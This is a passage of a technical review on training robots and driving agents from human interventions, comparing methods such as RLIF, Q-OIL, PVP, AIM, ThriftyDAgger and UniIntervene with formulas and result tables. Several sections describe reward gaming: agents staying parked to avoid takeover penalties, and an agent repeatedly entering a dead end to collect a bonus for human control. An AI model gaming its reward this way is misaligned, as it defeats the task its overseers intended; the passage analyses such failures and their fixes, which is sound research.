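Here δ is how much worse the agent's action must be than the person's before the person steps in, and ε measures how often the agent's actions differ from those of the two policies. Suppose the best return is 100, and the person acts at a level of 60 but judges at a level of 95. Ignoring the last term, DAgger's agent may fall 40 short of the best return, and RLIF's only 5. These are worst cases, so they do not guarantee that RLIF will do better than DAgger on any particular task.

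In simulation, RLIF did far better than its experts. The scores below use a scale on which 100 is a good expert, and all the experts were trained policies:

| Task | Expert's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
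| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 73 | 88 | 43 |

Most of the information clearly came from the timing of the interventions. But the simulated expert decided when to intervene using the Q values of a separate reference policy, which could be much better than the expert's own policy. It would be unusual for a teacher who is bad at walking to judge so well when to intervene, and RLIF's results worsened when the reference values became less accurate.

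In two small tests with real human operators, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in 20 minutes, with 100 per cent success, and to unfold a cloth with 95 per cent success.

If the only reward is a penalty for takeovers, an agent can get the highest possible return, 0, by doing nothing, as long as this provokes no takeover. HACO's agent stayed parked when each takeover carried a fixed penalty, and RLIF's agent could presumably do the same if people intervened only to prevent accidents. RLIF therefore needs a person who also intervenes when the agent is doing nothing.

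### A bonus for corrections, and how it can leak

*Q-OIL* (2026) adds a small bonus for intervention steps to a sparse task reward. The paper reports that real corrections are helpful but often far from the best action, so it uses them as hints about where to explore. The bonus encourages the agent to try what the person did, and the task reward measures how well those actions work.

A bonus for human control seems to encourage the same misbehaviour as the +1 reward. Suppose an agent in a small grid starts in a square with two exits. Going right leads through one more square to the goal, which gives a reward of 1. Going left leads into a dead end, where a person takes over and moves the agent back to the start. The discount factor is 0.9, and the person's step earns a bonus of 0.2.

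Going right is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. The person's step out of the dead end leads back to the start, so it is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 1.01. If a single Q network learns all this, TD learning passes the bonus back to the mistake of going left, which is then worth 0.9 × 1.01 = 0.91, more than going right. The best plan is now to enter the dead end repeatedly and wait for the person each time, and further updates raise the value of going left to about 0.95. Knox and Stone found this positive circuits problem with praise.

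Q-OIL avoids it with two sets of Q values, which the paper calls two critics:

task target = r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic target = r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy follows the optimistic values, but both targets take the value of the next step from the task values, which never include the bonus. In the grid, this gives:

| Action | One set of Q values | Two sets, as in Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
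| At the start, go right towards the goal | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| At the start, go left into the dead end | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| In the dead end, do what the person did | 1.05 | 1.01 |

With two sets of values, the agent still has a reason to copy the person's way out of the dead end, but no longer has a reason to enter it. The paper's example is a 20-by-20 grid with a noisy expert. With one set of values, the bonus spread to all the visited squares and the agent got stuck. With two, the values rose steadily towards the goal and the agent reached it.

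In the main experiments, the bonus was 0.025 per step, compared with 1 for success. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus under permanent human control would add up to 0.025 / 0.01 = 2.5, so it could outweigh the reward for success if it accumulated. In simulated robot-arm tasks, the version with one set of values performed worse as the bonus grew, while Q-OIL performed about equally well with any bonus from 0.01 to 0.5.

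Q-OIL also trains the policy to imitate the corrections, with a fairly low weight of 0.1. The bonus is meant to lose influence by itself as the agent improves, because intervention steps become a smaller share of the buffer. But each stored correction keeps its bonus, so the pull towards the person's action may persist in states where the person once intervened.

Two sets of Q values stop the bonus from spreading back to earlier actions, but the task reward can still spread back to mistakes. If the agent makes a mistake but a person rescues it and the attempt succeeds, the success may count in favour of the mistake. Luo and colleagues point this out in *ReF-HIL* for a method that trains on the recorded outcome of each attempt. In a related warning, HIL-SERL's developers advise operators against repeated long interventions that end in success, because these inflate the Q values early on and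 can make training unstable.

### Does value leak backwards in PVP?

PVP also passes value back to the steps before a takeover. Neither the PVP paper nor *Q-OIL* tests whether this is harmful, so what follows is inference from the equations.

The leak should be smaller than in a single-critic version of Q-OIL, because PVP's labels do not accumulate over a long rescue. The DQN version is the more exposed of the two because its targets leave out the −1 of the overridden action. In that version, a step that leads directly to a takeover can have a value of 0.99, while a good step 100 steps from the nearest correction has a value of at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. If both are available in the same state, the agent would choose the one that leads to the takeover.

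Q-OIL's solution would not carry over easily to PVP. Q-OIL stops the person's labels from propagating backward to earlier steps, but its task values still propagate a task reward. PVP has no task reward, so it has only the labels to propagate. Confining them to the corrected steps would leave the agent much like the version of PVP without the TD loss, which did far worse in MetaDrive.

### How well Q-OIL worked

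The first tests used three simulated tasks from Robomimic, a collection of robot-arm tasks. A program acted as the supervisor and took over when progress stalled, a rule the researchers had fitted to recordings of real people. Q-OIL succeeded more often than all six baselines, which included PVP, HIL-SERL, RLIF and HG-DAgger, and it learned from less experience. The choice of takeover rule matters, as HIL-SERL did better with random takeovers and HG-DAgger with takeovers triggered by single bad actions.

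Four people then supervised agents on two of the simulated tasks. Each person trained six methods or versions on both tasks, for 48 runs in total, and Q-OIL again performed best. HIL-SERL and RLIF learned almost nothing in the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available. PVP was not one of the six methods or versions tested, so no experiment with real people has compared it with Q-OIL.

On a real Franka robot arm, one person supervised training on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL succeeded 10 to 50 percentage points more often than the baselines and needed almost 30 per cent less human effort. The tests used only 10 to 20 attempts per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

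The most informative baseline is BC+RL, which combines behavior cloning on the corrections with a task reward. Q-OIL with a bonus of zero is the same as BC+RL, so the gap between them shows the effect of the bonus, not just of having a reward.

### Why a reward helped these robots but not PVP

These results seem to contradict Peng and colleagues' finding that PVP agents did worse in both MetaDrive and CARLA with the environment's reward added. Both findings can be right, because the rewards differed in kind. A success detector for a plug checks only whether the plug is in the socket, which leaves little room for interpretation. A driving simulator also rewards progress along the way, so its reward reflects a designer's opinion about how to drive, which may differ from the human driver's.

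The teachers also differed in skill. In MetaDrive, the human driver was still much better than the PVP agent, so the agent could improve a lot by becoming more like the driver. A robot arm that already does roughly what a clumsy operator did has to improve by some means other than copying the operator.

How the two signals are combined probably matters too, because MetaDrive's reward is on a much larger scale than PVP's labels. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise PVP and HACO for not regulating how the person's preferences and a task reward interact in shaping the policy. A single reward of 1 for arriving might suit PVP better, since all its values could then stay between −1 and 1, but Peng and colleagues tested only the simulators' own rewards.

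### How closely should the agent follow the person?

Once there is a task reward, imitation can hinder learning. *ReF-HIL* tests this directly on a real arm that had to route two cables into their slots. The method learns which actions are close to what people have done in each state, and the policy looks for the most valuable action among them. One version added a penalty for any departure from a reference action learned from human data, with the same weight as the reinforcement learning loss. After about 70 minutes, this version succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts, compared with 90 per cent for the normal one. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gap is large. Q-OIL's cloning term, which helped on a longer task, had only a tenth of this weight, so a small imitation term may be harmless.

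ReF-HIL first estimates Q values from successful human experience, then penalises the agent's Q network for assigning the reference action a value below that estimate. This helps the agent learn early in training that the first steps of a long task have value. ReF-HIL also lowers the values of up to ten of the agent's actions before each human takeover. Without these two changes, success at cable routing fell from 95 to 47 per cent. The complete method reached 90 per cent success on each of its five tasks after 18 to 63 minutes of training. Restricting the policy to human-like actions helped less consistently, and the arm did slightly better at assembling gears without the restriction.

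OHP-RL adjusts the person's influence state by state. It adds a loss that moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the overridden one, multiplied by a gate β. In the states where the person intervened, the program trains the gate towards

β = σ[Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, π(s))]

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the person's action has a Q value of 0.8 and the agent's has 0.3, the target is 0.62. Once the agent's action is just as good, it is 0.50. So the formula alone weakens the person's influence only slightly, but the program also pushes the gate towards 0 in states where the agent acts without help.

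Interventions can convey how a task should be done, which the task reward may not capture. In *OHP-RL*, a robot had to press a bell, and the success detector checked only whether it had done so. When trained without the preference loss, the arm tended to slide in sideways to reach the bell quickly, which could tip the bell over. Human supervisors had corrected such movements, and with the preference loss the arm came down from above.

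### Corrections for large pretrained robot models

The agents described so far began with little or no training. Many robots now start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that has already learned from many demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence improves such a model with a method called RECAP.

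In each round of RECAP, the robot attempts a task several hundred times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator also steps in to correct mistakes. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. An action that leaves the robot closer to success than this network predicted has a high advantage. The program adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input for each action and trains the model by supervised learning on all the data, good and bad. Afterwards, when the robot acts, the model's input always includes the positive label.

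Corrections always get the positive label, whatever the second network predicts. This assumes, as PVP does, that people correct well. But Amin and colleagues do not expect corrections to fix everything, because interventions disrupt the robot's work, and even experts are inconsistent and cannot improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot things it would not try, and rely on the reward for finer details.

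RECAP more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved failures, compared with a model that had learned the same tasks from demonstrations. For assembling cardboard boxes, each of two rounds used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions, and output per hour doubled. However, it is unclear how much the interventions contributed, because hourly output at folding T-shirts and shorts rose by 50 per cent without any corrections. In a stricter test, also without corrections, the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up in 97 per cent of attempts. A pretrained model already succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts, so it may need less human help than HIL-SERL's agents did.

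Retraining a whole model of this size takes a lot of data. It takes less to freeze the model and train a small policy that adjusts its movements. Q-OIL's researchers did this for two tasks that need two arms, again with BC+RL as the comparison. In the first, the robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. Q-OIL succeeded in 50 per cent of 30 attempts and BC+RL in none, although both usually managed to pick up the bottle. In the second, the robot had to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. Q-OIL succeeded in 70 per cent of ten attempts and BC+RL in 30 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few attempts. Q-OIL also needed less help. A person was in control for 18 per cent of its training steps in the first task and 11 per cent in the second, compared with 25 and 24 per cent for BC+RL.

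Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, also freeze the large model, but let the person's consistency decide how closely the small policy has to follow. Their program predicts how a person would correct each proposed movement, and how much such corrections vary in each direction of movement. It then limits the average of

(policy's action − predicted correction)² / variance of the corrections

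over all directions. Suppose people always lower a charger to nearly the same height but approach it from various sides, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4. A difference of 0.2 from the predicted correction then counts as 4 in height and only 0.25 sideways. The policy has to match the height closely and is free to find its own approach.

On three real tasks and one simulated one, BEE averaged 91.2 per cent success. RLT, another method that learns from corrections to a frozen model, averaged 57.5 per cent, and the frozen model alone averaged 38.8 per cent. In the phone-charging task, the frozen model alone succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts, and BEE raised this to 100 per cent. With the same amount of training, RLT lowered it to 58 per cent, and RLT needed about three times as much data to reach 97 per cent.

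## Who should decide when the person steps in, and how much help is needed?

Most figures for human effort so far count only the steps in which a person was in control. They leave out the time spent watching, so a person who rarely intervenes can still have to watch constantly.

### Control, attention and interruptions

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) ran PVP for 2,000 steps in MetaDrive with a trained network as the expert. The expert drove for about 400 steps, or 19 per cent, but it also decided when to take over, so it had to check every step the agent took. Cai and colleagues therefore count all 2,000 steps as expert-involved. At ten steps a second, a person in the same role would drive for about 40 seconds but have to pay attention for the full three minutes and 20 seconds.

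Interruptions have a cost of their own, because a person needs time to understand the situation before taking control. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, express the burden on the person as

burden = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of interventions, I is their average length in steps, and L is the time lost in switching to the person and back. If each switch costs 30 steps, ten interventions of 20 steps have a burden of 500, while a single intervention of 200 steps has a burden of 230. The person drives for 200 steps either way. The formula leaves out watching, so it suits a person who does something else until the agent asks for help.

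### Asking when the agent is in doubt

HG-DAgger, PVP and HIL-SERL are human-gated, meaning the person decides when to take control. In a robot-gated method, the agent decides, so the person can look away or supervise several robots, provided the agent can detect when it needs help.

An early rule for this came from Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*. Like HG-DAgger, their agent uses several networks and measures its doubt by how much their actions vary. The networks tend to disagree most in states unlike the training data. The agent acts on the networks' average, but only if it passes two tests:

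variance of the networks' actions ≤ χ

‖average action − expert's action‖² ≤ τ

If three networks steer at −0.1, 0 and 0.1 on an ordinary road, the variance is about 0.007. Beside unfamiliar roadworks, they steer at −0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, and the variance is 0.21. The average is 0 both times, so the problem is detectable only from the variance.

The second test needs the expert's action at every step. A trained network can supply this automatically, but a person would have to keep steering even though the car would rarely follow their input. *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out that this has the advantage that a person who is already steering needs no time to react. But the full rule doesn't save the person any attention. Later comparisons, including the one by Cai and colleagues, use only the agent's doubt to decide when to request help.

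Menda and colleagues tried the doubt test and the action test on a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot, with computer programs as experts. On the running robot, the doubt test alone produced better agents than the action test alone, for the same loss of performance during training. The action test can miss danger because an agent can match the expert's action by chance in a dangerous state it knows nothing about.

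The doubt test treats unfamiliar states as dangerous and familiar ones as safe, because experts usually avoid danger. It fails where the expert regularly has to pass close to danger. A driver who squeezes between the same parked cars every day produces plenty of training data for that gap, but can still easily scrape a mirror there. Menda and colleagues call such places bottleneck states and leave them as an open problem.

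### A risk test and a help budget

ThriftyDAgger adds a second reason to ask:

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q_G(s, a)

Q_G is the estimated chance that the agent will complete the task from this point, discounted for the time it takes. ThriftyDAgger learns this estimate by TD learning from a signal of 1 at the goal, so it needs a way to detect success. A robot arm that has wedged a ring against a peg may be in a familiar situation and still have a low chance of finishing, so the risk is high.

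The person sets a help budget, such as 1 per cent of steps, and the program uses it to choose the thresholds for novelty and risk. With a 1 per cent budget, each threshold is the level that 1 per cent of the agent's past states exceed. Either test can trigger a request, so the total can be higher than the budget. In one experiment, novelty triggered requests in 1.15 per cent of steps and risk in 0.79 per cent. The budget doesn't limit how long each intervention lasts. Control returns to the agent when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median of its past states. This test is stricter than the one for requesting help, so control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

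Hoque and colleagues tested this with a person who used a keyboard to help a simulated arm place a ring over a peg. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, two earlier robot-gated methods, ask when they predict that the agent's action would differ too much from the person's. The effort figures cover successful training attempts only:

| Method | Who decides | Interventions per attempt | Human steps per attempt | Success when acting alone |
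|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| LazyDAgger | Agent | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| SafeDAgger | Agent | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often than HG-DAgger but kept them in control for longer. By the burden formula, it demanded less of the person only if each switch counted as more than about 38 steps. It also collected about 4,150 human steps during training, compared with 1,700 for HG-DAgger, so some of its higher success may come from having more data. But more data was not enough by itself, since a version without the novelty test collected about 2,550 human steps and succeeded in only 49 per cent of attempts.

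The stronger evidence comes from ten people who each supervised three simulated arms at once. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three arms throughout. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a card-matching game until an arm signaled that it needed help. In a 350-step session, people steered for about as many steps with HG-DAgger (198) as with ThriftyDAgger (179), but HG-DAgger required their attention for all 350. The arms also completed more tasks with ThriftyDAgger, an average of 9.2 compared with 5.1, because people using HG-DAgger struggled to monitor three arms at once.

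In this experiment, an arm could stop and wait until the person was free. The arms stood idle for 26 steps on average, which is harmless for an arm holding a ring but would be dangerous for a car in traffic.

### How AIM learns when the person would object

An agent's uncertainty can differ from the person's judgement about when help is needed. In a MetaDrive example from Cai and colleagues, the car ahead suddenly turned right and the expert wanted to take over, but the uncertainty measure did not trigger a request for help. It did trigger one on a curve that the agent had already learned to drive. Their Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) instead uses the expert's past interventions to learn when the expert would object.

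AIM reverses the signs of PVP's labels. Its proxy value, Q_I, is low for the expert's action and high for an action that the expert would override:

AIM loss = [Q_I(s, a_h) + 1]² + f [Q_I(s, aₙ) − 1]²

f = 1 if ‖aₙ − a_h‖² > ε, and 0 otherwise

The states come from the human buffer, but aₙ is the action the agent would choose there now, whatever it proposed at the time. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the expert once steered left at −0.6 to avoid the traffic cone. An untrained agent would steer right at 0.3. The squared difference is 0.81, which is above ε, so the agent's action gets the label +1. Once the agent has learned to steer at −0.5, the squared difference is only 0.01 and the +1 label disappears. The −1 label on the expert's very similar action then pulls the value down, so the agent is less likely to ask for help at cones.

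AIM also uses PVP's TD loss to pass these values back to steps without an intervention. In PVP, this could give a high value to the drift that led to a takeover, but AIM treats a high value as a reason to ask for help, so the agent can ask before it makes the mistake. The published equation uses the highest value at the next step, which belongs to the action the expert would object to most. If implemented as written, the equation could make the agent ask too early, even when it would have chosen a good action.

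Q_I decides only when to ask. The policy itself learns by cloning the expert's actions, as in HG-DAgger. Training runs as follows:

1. The expert watches the first one or two drives and intervenes freely, which provides the first labels.
2. The program calculates Q_I for the current policy's action in the states of the agent buffer. It sets a threshold β at the value that the top 5 per cent exceed.
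3. When Q_I(s, aₙ) is above β, the agent asks for help and the expert takes control.
4. While the expert drives, the agent keeps proposing actions. It gets control back once the squared difference between its proposal and the expert's action is ε or less.

After the first drives, the program sets ε to the average squared difference over the steps the expert controlled. If the agent buffer holds 1,000 steps, β is roughly the 50th highest value.

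Because β is set relative to the stored states, about 5 per cent of them will always be above it, even if the agent drives perfectly. Cai and colleagues attribute the falling intervention rate to falling values of Q_I, but this cannot fully explain it. Interventions also end sooner when the agent's proposals match the expert's, and the states the agent now visits may have lower values than the old ones in the buffer.

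### AIM's results at equal attention

Cai and colleagues gave every method a budget of 2,000 expert-involved steps in MetaDrive and trained each one five times. They then tested the agents alone on new roads:

| Method | Who decides | Steps under expert control | Total training steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Agent | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |
| PVP | Expert | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
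| EnsembleDAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| Behaviour cloning | – | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33% |

AIM came close to the expert's own success rate of 84 per cent. But AIM gathered 7,700 steps of driving while PVP gathered 2,000, and AIM used almost five times as many expert actions. The comparison is fair if human attention is the scarce resource, since nobody had to watch 5,800 of AIM's steps. It doesn't show that AIM learns more than PVP from the same experience, and PVP's best results with people came after 40,000 steps. The comparison with ThriftyDAgger is clearer, because ThriftyDAgger had more driving data and slightly more expert data than AIM but did much worse.

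Another test suggests that AIM requests help at useful moments. The researchers trained new agents by cloning alone on the expert actions that AIM had requested. These agents performed almost as well as agents trained on the same number of expert actions from PVP, where the expert chose when to step in. AIM's advantage therefore seems to come from having the expert spend time driving instead of watching. Without the TD loss, success fell to 57 per cent.

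In a four-room grid game, AIM succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts with 400 expert steps, compared with 42 per cent for ThriftyDAgger and 34 per cent for PVP.

The expert in all these tests was a network, which needs no time to look up and understand the traffic. Suppose AIM's 1,900 expert steps came from 190 requests, each leading to a ten-step intervention. If a person needed another 30 steps, or three seconds, to respond to each request, the total would be 190 × 40 = 7,600 steps, about as much effort as watching the whole run. How much effort AIM saves real people would therefore depend on how long its interventions last and how quickly a person can respond.

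### Letting people judge the requests

AIM relies on an expert who drives well, whereas AGSA, which did better than PVP with inexperienced students, relies more on the students' judgement. In each state, a separate gating agent compares the Q values of asking for help and leaving the car in control, and picks the option with the higher value. After a request, the person says whether help was needed, drives for a fixed number of steps, and then says whether they drove better than the last time they took over. A reward model learns from these comparisons, and the gating agent learns from both kinds of answer.

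The driving agent learns from penalties, as in RLIF, except that each penalty comes from a request instead of a human takeover. The agent never trains on the person's driving.

In the survey by Xue and colleagues, the students found AGSA much less demanding than PVP. They rated the concentration it required at 1.6 out of 5 and their anxiety at 2.0. However, AGSA's agents hit something or left the road almost six times per test drive, about as often as PVP's.

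In the same experiment, EnsembleDAgger needed the students for 17,300 of its 20,000 training steps, and its agents never completed a test drive. So a robot-gated method with a poor rule for when to ask for help can take almost as much human attention as a human-gated one, while the agent learns less.

### Asking for a reset

Sometimes a robot needs someone to pick up an object it has dropped, and no demonstration will help. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), Xie, Tajwar and colleagues call a state irreversible if the agent cannot recover from it without outside help. Their method, PAINT, trains a network to recognise such states. The agent asks for a reset when the network puts the probability that its current state is irreversible above 50%, so the request comes after the mistake.

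PAINT also teaches the agent to avoid these mistakes. An action that leads to an irreversible state gets the Q value

(lowest possible reward − ε) / (1 − γ)

where ε is a small extra penalty. This is the return for receiving less than the worst reward forever.

The person does not have to label every step to train the network, because all steps before the mug fell are reversible and all steps after it are irreversible. The program can pick the middle step for the person to label, then the middle step of the half that contains the change, and so on. With this method, the person needs to label only about 15 of 25,000 steps.

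In two simulated object-handling tasks, *When to Ask for Help* reports 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one in every 25,000 steps, which is up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods needed. The person can do other work between resets, which is reasonable when the worst outcome is a dropped mug but would not be if the irreversible state were a collision.

### Replacing the person's corrections

A person still has to answer requests for help. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a second system to make most of the corrections. They add it to HIL-SERL, in which operators spend much of their time helping a robot that is safe but making no progress.

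UniIntervene first learns from recorded successes and failures to estimate progress, V, from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at success. It then looks for a lack of progress over the last eight steps:

R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − ΔVᵢ), for i from 0 to 7

Here ΔVᵢ is the change in V i steps ago. Suppose V is 0.4. If it has not changed for eight steps, R is 0.017. If it has risen by 0.01 at each step, as it would in a smooth attempt of 100 steps, R is −0.017. A network predicts R, and UniIntervene takes over when the prediction is 0 or higher. Looking at several steps keeps UniIntervene from taking over every time V dips briefly, for example while the robot adjusts its grip.

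To correct the robot, UniIntervene searches a memory of earlier attempts for a time when the robot was in similar trouble. Each entry includes a better state that the robot reached later in the same attempt. A recovery policy, trained to imitate such recoveries, then moves the robot towards that state. A human operator can still take over if the robot does something unsafe.

Deng and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with human operators. The five tasks included inserting a memory module and folding a towel:

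| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HIL-SERL with failure prediction | 77% | 24.6% |
| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

Human control fell by 57 per cent, with reductions in all five tasks. The reported 8.6 per cent improvement in success is relative. The absolute gain was 7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with only 20 test attempts per task. The memory came partly from earlier human interventions, and the 14.6 per cent does not include the work of collecting them.

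*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the same group's next system, learns during training, instead of beforehand, when to help. A scheduler chooses among the agent's own policy, a controller that steers the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration, and CodePolicy, which carries out a programmed plan for the task, such as opening the gripper and trying the grasp again. The scheduler learns a Q value for each choice from the task reward, minus penalties for using either form of help and for taking a long time.

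A scheduler that finds a reliable helper early might never detect that the agent has improved. UniIntervene++ therefore sets aside periods when the agent must act alone. It measures how far the arm advances along the demonstrated path and lengthens these periods after several good results. In a ring-moving task, the agent's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent as its success rate rose from 0 to 88 per cent.

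Over five real tasks, UniIntervene++ averaged 89.7 per cent success with a person in control for 0.77 per cent of training steps. HIL-SERL and the original UniIntervene both averaged 83.7 per cent success, with a person in control for 54 and 19 per cent of steps respectively. So the original UniIntervene again used less human control than HIL-SERL, but this time it did not succeed more often.

Automatic help was still active for more than half of UniIntervene++'s training steps. Much of its success depended on CodePolicy, since the agents never succeeded in the two tasks where Lin and colleagues removed it. CodePolicy needs a plan suited to each task and a way to locate the objects. The 0.77 per cent figure excludes the work of preparing these and the time spent watching the robot, although a person must remain available to stop it in an emergency.

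### When can the person look away?

The main case for human gating is that an agent cannot ask for help with a danger it does not recognise, which is also Peng and colleagues' objection to passive methods. Xue and colleagues show a car in MetaDrive heading in a dangerous direction while its estimated uncertainty remains low. AIM should do better where an expert has objected to something similar before, but it has no such experience with a new kind of danger. UniIntervene detects a lack of progress, so it could miss a robot that is making good progress towards a task while its elbow is about to hit someone.

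The case for robot gating becomes stronger as the agent improves. An operator who intervenes once an hour still has to watch for the whole hour, so each correction requires more attention than it did at the start of training. But the agent may be worst at detecting the mistakes that remain, so a drop in its requests for help is weak evidence that it is safe to stop watching.

Who decides when the person steps in should depend mainly on whether the robot can stop and wait, and whether somebody can undo its mistakes. An arm sorting soft objects behind a barrier meets both conditions, so constant supervision would waste a person's time. A car on a public road meets neither, so someone has to watch the road, though the car's requests for help may also be useful.

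### How much help does a task need?

The amount of human help needed varies by task, even with the same method. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, HIL-SERL needed human control for 29 per cent of steps to learn to pick up an aubergine and 50 per cent to learn to fold a towel. Cloth can end up in many more arrangements than an aubergine, and the robot often has to let go and grip it again.

The agent's initial ability matters at least as much. A large pretrained model, given only 20 demonstrations per task and no interventions, picked up the aubergine in 95 per cent of attempts, compared with 90 per cent for HIL-SERL. But it inserted the memory module in only 10 per cent of attempts, compared with 85 per cent for HIL-SERL. Corrections were therefore unnecessary for picking up the aubergine but very valuable for inserting the memory module, which demands a precision that the demonstrations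 had not taught.

The amount of help needed also depends heavily on the person and the set-up. To learn to wipe a whiteboard, HIL-SERL needed human control for 31 per cent of steps in Deng and colleagues' experiments and 63 per cent in Lin and colleagues', although the same group ran both on the same type of robot arm. For folding a towel, the figures were 50 and 77 per cent.

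## How reliable are human interventions?

Most of these methods assume that the supervisor notices every serious mistake and corrects it well. In an appendix to the PVP paper, Peng and colleagues work out what follows if supervisors sometimes miss a mistake or make one themselves.

### A limit on unwanted actions

Their result limits the expected number of unwanted actions during training, meaning actions that go against what the person intends:

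expected unwanted actions ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

The total is discounted like a return, so later actions count less. The missed-intervention rate κ is the probability that the agent does something unwanted and the person lets it happen. The human error rate ε is the probability that the person's own action is unwanted, and ψ is the intervention rate.

In MetaDrive with a keyboard, the intervention rate was 0.37. Suppose that κ is 0.01 and ε is 0.02. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is

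(0.01 + 0.02 × 0.37) / (1 − 0.99) = 0.0174 / 0.01 = 1.74

A car that did something unwanted at every step would reach 100, so a limit of 1.74 corresponds to one unwanted action in about 57 steps, or roughly 700 in a run of 40,000. Missed interventions (κ) matter more here than human errors (ε), since halving κ lowers the limit to 1.24, while halving ε lowers it only to 1.37.

However, the proof has a gap, because Peng and colleagues define κ and ε as averages over the states that the person would visit when driving alone, but apply them to the states that the person and the agent visit together. A good driver rarely heads for a traffic cone, so a low error rate on ordinary drives is a poor measure of how well the same driver can rescue a car that is about to hit one. This is distribution shift again, but now the person is in unfamiliar states.

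Averaging over the right states would not be enough either, because people may make most of their errors during takeovers. If ε averages 0.02 over all steps, but every error falls within the 37 per cent of steps that the person controls, the human error term is 0.02 instead of 0.0074 and the limit rises to 3.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem in an earlier version of the argument, written for HACO, by assuming that both error rates hold in every state, which is a demanding assumption about a person. Measuring both rates under shared control also fixes the problem, with κ taken over all steps and ε only over the steps the person controls. The formula then holds, but it does little more than add the unwanted actions the person missed to the ones the person performed. It is still a useful guide to what researchers should measure, though Peng and colleagues give no measured value for either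 rate.

The formula also covers only what the car does while somebody supervises it. Peng and colleagues cite the same appendix for their claim that poor human behaviour damages learning, but the formula does not show this.

### How well people correct a robot

The most detailed evidence on real interventions comes from *Q-OIL*. Eight people who knew how to control a robot remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. They watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, and humans were in control for about 40,000 of them.

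People tended to step in when progress had stalled or reversed, not after single bad actions. This held for all eight people and all three tasks. According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they had been instructed to do so, the instruction would partly explain this pattern.

To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a reference policy and value function for each task. The only reward comes with success, so a value indicates how far away success is. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a value of 0.904 means ten steps and a value of 0.818 means 20. They then scored each action as

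score = steps to the goal after this action / steps to the goal after the best action

If the best action leads to success in 10 steps and the person's action leads to success in 20, the score is 2. The reference policy scores 1.00 by definition. Recorded human demonstrations averaged 1.91, and corrections averaged 3.16.

The researchers also measured, per step, how much closer to the goal each intervention brought the robot. An intervention that lasts ten steps and shortens the remaining distance from 40 steps to 34 scores 0.6, and one that lengthens it to 43 scores −0.3. The reference policy would score about 1. In the study, 83 per cent of interventions scored below 1, and 30 per cent scored below 0, which means they moved the robot away from the goal.

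These figures measure speed according to a learned value function, which may differ from what the person wanted. In the bell-pressing task from *OHP-RL*, the arm's sideways approach was quick but could tip the bell over. A person who made the arm come down from above would have scored badly for a sensible correction. Averaging ratios also gives heavy weight to states near the goal. Four wasted steps produce a score of 3 if the goal is two steps away, but only 1.08 if it is 50 steps away. The value function may also be least accurate in the awkward states where people take over.

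Some corrections also simply differed from what the robot eventually learned. According to the reference value function, the final policies' actions were at least as good as the human actions in the same states, although policies and people both succeeded in about 70 to 80 per cent of attempts. The researchers suggest that people and robots settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right.

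Even so, the results are a problem for methods that always treat the human action as better. Depending on the participant, the human action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. PVP would label the human action +1 and the robot's −1 every time, so if the reference values are right, it would have put 30 to 48 per cent of these pairs in the wrong order. Car drivers' corrections may be more reliable, since a steering wheel is much easier to use than a 3D mouse that moves a robot arm.

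### What simulated experts leave out

Human supervision is slow and expensive, so researchers often develop their methods with simulated experts. A typical simulated expert takes over as soon as the agent chooses a bad action and then performs the task well, but the participants in *Q-OIL* did not take over that promptly or perform the task well.

The researchers therefore built a simulated supervisor that looks at recent progress:

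probability of taking over = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

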